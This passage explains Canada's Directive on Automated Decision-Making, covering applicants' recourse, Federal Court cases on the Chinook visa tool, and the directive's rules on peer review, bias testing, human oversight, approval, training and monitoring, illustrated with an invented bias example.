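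The woman in Lagos would have the same options as before the directive. She could apply again or ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review. If she won, the court would normally send her application to a different officer instead of granting the visa. Telling people about their options is still useful, especially where a programme has an internal review that clients tend to overlook, and it may keep some disputes out of court. The 2023 amendments did not change the clause, although departments must now mention recourse in the explanation itself.

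*To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* (Karanicolas, 2019), written within three weeks of the directive taking effect, praises the transparency provisions as a "game-changer" for public debate. But it recommends adding a dedicated procedure for complaints and feedback from individuals and communities, including a formal way to report biased results. A community group could then report that a system seems to delay people from one country, even if no single decision looks wrong. An appeal can't do this because it only lets a refused applicant contest her own decision. The article's praise was for the provisions as written, and in practice departments were slow to publish their impact assessments.

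Clients also have no right to opt out of automation, even at Levels I and II, where the directive allows decisions with no direct human involvement. Bitar and colleagues suggest that Canada might need legislation to create an equivalent of Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions.

Even that right would not help the woman in Lagos, because an officer makes the final decision on her visa. As Daly notes, the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. New York City's law on hiring tools is closer to what she would need, because it lets candidates request an alternative selection process.

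### Relying on the directive in court

A refused applicant probably cannot enforce the directive in court. Daly classifies it as soft law, meaning rules that guide officials but are not legally binding. The directive has a section on consequences, despite Daly's claim that it provides no sanctions, but only the government can impose them. An applicant could still argue that the government created a legitimate expectation by publishing the directive, because Canadian courts sometimes hold officials to procedures they have clearly promised. No Federal Court decision seems to have settled that argument, or even to have cited the directive.

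The applicant has better arguments under ordinary administrative law. Visa officers usually owe study permit applicants only a light duty of fairness, but in *Opakunbi v Canada* the Federal Court (2021) found that an officer had breached it. A Nigerian student's uncle had sworn that he would support his nephew and had already paid a $1,500 tuition deposit. The officer doubted that the two were related, citing "limited documents", and refused the permit without asking the student. The court held that the officer should have given the student a chance to respond, and that officers must always explain why an applicant's evidence is insufficient. Procedural fairness can therefore require a chance to respond before a refusal, which the directive does not require, but procedural fairness does not necessarily require an explanation of the software.

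Daly, drawing on Teresa Scassa's article *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision Making* (2021), identifies other gaps between the directive and administrative law. The directive does not address the rule that an official who holds a statutory power generally can't delegate it to another person or a machine without statutory authority. This gap matters less for visas because immigration law has its own provision on automation. The directive also does not address automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily.

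The directive also does not generally require a human decision-maker at the lower impact levels, even when a case calls for professional or moral judgement. Daly gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automation to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Its decisions were reversible, so it might not have counted as high-impact under the directive, despite the scandal that followed.

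Most of the Federal Court cases on visa software concern Chinook, an Excel-based tool that shows officers application data and offers them ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the court held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). In *Luk* (2024), the court added that help from AI would not by itself make a decision unfair, according to HR Insider's *Is A Decision-Maker’s Use Of AI Unfair?*. Applicants have had more success challenging the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the court set aside a refusal made up largely of boilerplate, apparently from Chinook, because the reasoning was illogical.

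The Federal Court (2024) took the same approach in *Mehrara v Canada*, which concerned an Iranian woman's application for a study permit. Her lawyers argued that the court could not review the refusal properly without the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet from Chinook. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why her remaining family ties in Iran were too weak, or dealt with her detailed evidence about her study and career plans. He held that the records her lawyers wanted were not relevant to these errors. But he warned that the government's daily deletion of such material "may not reflect best practice", and that the record might be incomplete in another case, particularly one with risk indicators.

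Technology mattered more in *Barre* (2022), which Daly presents as a success for judicial review. A tribunal had revoked two people's refugee status based on photo comparisons, which the two suspected came from facial recognition software. The court quashed the decision, mostly because the tribunal had not adequately explained why it refused to look into whether the software was used.

None of this settles the directive's legal force. Battista did not mention the directive in *Mehrara*, and Chinook dates from 2018, so the exemption for older systems may apply to it. The immigration department also maintains that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions. A better test would be a case in which the application went through the triage system and the refusal letter omitted the explanation required since 2023.

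The explanations the directive requires could help applicants even if the courts never enforce it. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants must show how the technology affected their case but often lack the information to do so. A letter describing the system's role and output would give them some of that information.

In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Administrative Law Matters, Daly concludes from *Mehrara* that judicial review is a poor way to find out about government software, and suggests access-to-information requests and statutory reform instead. Tao, an immigration lawyer who gave evidence about Chinook in *Mehrara*, also favours legislation. Tao's *Fair Process* (2025) proposes writing procedural protections into the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which would give applicants rights they could enforce in court.

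## How systems must be tested, reviewed and supervised

The directive requires checks meant to keep faulty systems from launching and to catch faults that appear later. Legal advice, security assessment, data checks, bias testing, monitoring and public reporting apply to every system the directive covers, even at Level I. The other checks depend on the impact level. The table lists these as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set them out in the 2021 edition.

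| Check | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert, or a journal article | One expert, or a journal article | Two experts, or a journal article |
| Human role | None required | None required | Intervention points and a human final decision | Intervention points and a human final decision |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
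| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Contingency plan | None | None | Required | Required |

### Legal and security advice

The project team must consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage, before anyone builds or buys a system. Better code cannot fix some legal problems, such as a statute that does not let an official delegate a decision to software. The directive does not require the team to follow or publish the lawyers' advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers had doubts.

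In its 2024 consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed requiring teams to consult their lawyers "during the concept stage" instead of "from the concept stage". This could let a team stop consulting its lawyers once design work begins, which is when many of the detailed questions come up.

The team must also assess security risks while it develops the system and choose safeguards under the government's general security policy.

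### Suppliers' software and government source code

When a department buys a system, the contract must let the government access and test it if a specific audit, investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case requires this, and authorise outside experts to do the same. If the software has a proprietary licence, the contract must also require the supplier to deliver every released version to the department. Without these terms, a department sued over a refusal might be unable to find out how its software had handled the application.

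The list of occasions omits the bias tests and peer review that come before launch. A department needs access for those too, so it should explicitly negotiate that access. The delivery rule suits packaged software better than a model that runs on the supplier's own servers, because the department may never hold a copy of the model. Bitar and colleagues point to a government list of more than 100 prequalified AI suppliers that could meet the directive's requirements, but being on the list does not set the terms of a contract.

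The drafters began with a much stricter rule for code that the government owns. The draft checklist in the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* would have required departments to publish all the source code their systems used, except code for secret systems, and to buy only software with open licences. A department that wanted to withhold code would have had to get approval from the Enterprise Architecture Review Board and publish its reasons.

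The 2021 edition instead requires departments to release only custom code that the government owns, with three exceptions:

- code that processes data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C, the highest grade for sensitive information outside the national interest
- code that the government could withhold under the Access to Information Act
- code that the Chief Information Officer exempts

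Departments also decide who may access the released code, so it may not be public. Code reveals more about a system of fixed rules than about a machine-learning model, whose behaviour depends largely on values learned from data. The Secretariat removed the Chief Information Officer's exemption in 2023, and its 2024 consultation draft left out the duty to release code.

### Data quality and bias tests

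Before launch, a department must check that its system's data is relevant, accurate and up to date. It must also develop processes to test the data for unintended bias and anything else that could make outcomes unfair. The directive does not specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. A department can therefore comply by having a process, and the public may never learn what the tests found, as with the employment insurance model.

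A model can also be biased even when its data passes every test. Suppose a department trains a model on 1,000 past benefit claims to predict which claimants are ineligible. The records are correct and include seasonal workers in proportion to their share of all claimants. The model considers only whether a claimant had a long gap between jobs, and everyone without one is eligible.

| Invented training data | Year-round workers | Seasonal workers | Total |
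|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Long gap, ineligible | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Long gap, eligible | 20 | 54 | 74 |

Training pushes the model towards the rule with the fewest mistakes. Clearing everyone would produce 86 mistakes, while flagging everyone with a long gap produces 74, so the model learns to flag long gaps. It then wrongly flags 20 of the 820 eligible year-round workers (2%) and 54 of the 94 eligible seasonal workers (57%). The data is accurate and representative, but long gaps are normal in seasonal work, and the model doesn't use the type of work. A model that did could flag only year-round workers with long gaps, and would make 26 mistakes.

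Comparing error rates between the two groups before launch would have revealed this problem. The original directive did not require this comparison because its bias tests covered only data. Bitar and colleagues thought the duty to monitor outcomes arguably covered biased models, but monitoring starts only once the system is affecting real people. In an advisory guideline, the government told departments to consider bias when choosing a model. Since the April 2023 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has required departments to test the underlying model as well as the data.

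The 2023 text still sets no limit on unequal error rates. It requires input data to be accurate but does not explicitly require testing how often a system's outputs are correct. The 2024 consultation draft would expand the pre-launch tests to cover accuracy and possible human rights violations.

Another gap in the original data rules was that they covered the data going into a system but not the scores and rankings it produced. Departments had to document their systems' decisions, but Bitar and colleagues were unsure whether this included a score that an official used to make a decision. Departments must now keep both input and output data traceable and protected, and dispose of them lawfully. Such records could help a court in a dispute like *Mehrara*.

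### Peer review

Peer review begins at Level II. At Levels II and III, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, who can come from any level of government, a university or college, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. An advisory board specified by the Secretariat can also do the review. Level IV requires at least two experts, and any from the federal government must work for the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

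Alternatively, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Level IV, one article can replace both experts, which is a weak safeguard for the systems with the highest impact. The journal's referees would judge a written description and would have little reason to check the impact assessment or test the software.

The original clause on peer review was a single sentence that did not specify what the expert should examine, whether the review had to come before launch, or whether the public could see it. Separate rules on notice required departments to publish the results of any reviews at Levels III and IV, so the lack of a publication rule mattered most at Level II. Bitar and colleagues argued that the public needed an outside opinion because project teams complete their own impact assessments. The 2023 amendments require departments to publish the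 full review or a plain-language summary before launch.

The government had never run this kind of review, so it asked two University of Ottawa researchers, Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar, to design a process. According to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, the researchers found no other country doing similar reviews, so they borrowed from privacy assessments, environmental assessments and research ethics boards. They then tested the process in workshops with officials from several departments, including some who were reviewing an AI tool at the time.

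In the workshops, Bronson and Millar found that departments assigned responsibility ad hoc. Their 2020 report therefore specified who was responsible for each step. It also recommended a team of AI ethics experts to work across government, and written records that would remain when officials changed jobs. Millar warned that suppliers can spend a lot of time preparing documents for reviewers, and that departments should plan for this when they buy a system.

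The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat did not publish official guidance on peer review until January 2025, almost six years after the directive took effect. Its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* draws on Bronson and Millar's report and suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience. They should first check the answers in the impact assessment and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them, because an incorrect level could mean that the department has planned too few safeguards.

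The reviewers look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model and the department's plans for managing risks. Their report separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. At Level IV, they must produce at least two independent reports. Reviewers get access to the model only "where possible" and don't have to reproduce its results, so a review can consist mostly of reading the department's own documents.

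The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment and earlier work on the project as possible conflicts of interest, and it advises against using the department's own staff or having two departments review each other's systems. A department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason, but the guide only encourages departments to publish their responses. The Secretariat did not include the cross-government team of experts in the guide, so most departments must find their own reviewers.

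The immigration department had good reason to reject the National Research Council's suggestion to use more complex models for visa triage. Even if those models had been more accurate, they could have made it harder to follow the directive's rules on explaining refusals. The guide now recommends several reviewers whose combined expertise covers both technical and ethical questions.

### Human intervention

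At Levels I and II, software may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. A Level III benefits system might send claims with conflicting income records to an officer, then have an officer decide every claim after seeing the software's recommendation.

The directive does not specify how much time or information the officer must have. An officer who spends two minutes on each file and sees little beyond a recommended refusal could satisfy the directive's wording. This is a serious weakness because of automation bias, which Bitar and colleagues acknowledge can interfere with human oversight. Discussing hiring tools, they add that involving a person would not necessarily remove the risk of discrimination, because the software's output can distort that person's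 judgement.

A department would meet the human intervention requirement whether its officers checked the software's recommendations carefully or usually deferred to them. Suppose the software recommends decisions on 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. Careful officers might catch 40 of the errors, leaving 10 people with a wrong decision, while officers who usually defer might catch only five, leaving 45.

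The original directive did not require departments to record how often officers overrode a system, so the Secretariat had no routine way to compare departments' override rates. The 2024 consultation draft would require departments to record overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and to act on what they find. Even then, a low override rate could mean that the software is accurate or that officers are deferring to it. A department could find out which by having officers decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendations, then comparing their decisions with those recommendations.

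The EDPS (2026), the European Union's data protection supervisor, advises that how well human oversight works depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation carries it out. It recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk systems, supported by training and technical safeguards. One such safeguard is hiding the software's analysis from officers, as in visa triage. This works only when the software sorts cases, because officers have to see the output of software meant to advise them on a decision.

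### Approval, training and contingency plans

Under the 2021 edition, a department needs its deputy head's approval to operate a Level III system and the Treasury Board's approval for a Level IV system. The directive requires no approval at Levels I and II.

The drafts were stricter about Level II than the final directive. In the draft checklist, systems at Levels II to IV needed approval from the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, and Level IV systems also needed specific authority from the Treasury Board. AJCACT reported that by November 2018 the drafters had given the decision on Levels II and III to the deputy head. The final directive required no approval at Level II, so the visa triage system did not need it.

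The Treasury Board probably sees few systems under this rule, because the scoring makes Level IV hard to reach. The Secretariat's 2024 proposals would give it more information about lower-level systems. Before any launch, the responsible official would have to approve a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements and is fair, effective and transparent, then send it to the Secretariat.

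Staff training is meant to enable employees to review, explain and oversee a system. At Level II, documentation on the system's design and functions is enough. Level III requires training courses, and at Level IV these must recur and the department must be able to verify that employees have completed them. Training is one of the directive's few safeguards against automation bias, but the directive does not specifically require courses to cover that bias. The training requirements are also light for Level II systems such as visa triage, where officers make the final decisions even though the directive doesn't require them to.

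Departments need contingency plans or backup systems at Levels III and IV in case a system becomes unavailable. Bitar and colleagues list technical failures, cyber-attacks, natural disasters and a decision to suspend the system as possible causes. Planning for suspension matters for fairness as well as continuity, because a department that cannot process claims without its software will be reluctant to switch it off when it finds a problem. The 2023 amendments aligned the wording with the government's security rules. The 2024 consultation draft no longer listed continuity planning as a separate requirement, perhaps because those rules already cover it.

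### Monitoring and public reporting

After launch, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule to catch unintended results and check that the system complies with the law and the directive. Even a well-tested system needs this monitoring. If seasonal work became more common, for example, the benefits model described earlier would wrongly flag a growing share of claimants without any change to its code. The directive lets the department set the schedule, whereas the draft checklist called for ongoing monitoring and routine tests of the data.

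Departments must also publish information on how effectively and efficiently each system meets the programme's objectives. The draft checklist would have made these reports annual and required departments to give the Secretariat information on results and compliance when asked. The 2021 edition contains neither requirement. It also does not define effectiveness, so a department could report that a system had shortened waiting times without saying how many of its decisions were wrong.

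The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed its guidance on these reports as "upcoming" during the consultation that closed in January 2025. By then, departments had been required to report for more than four years.
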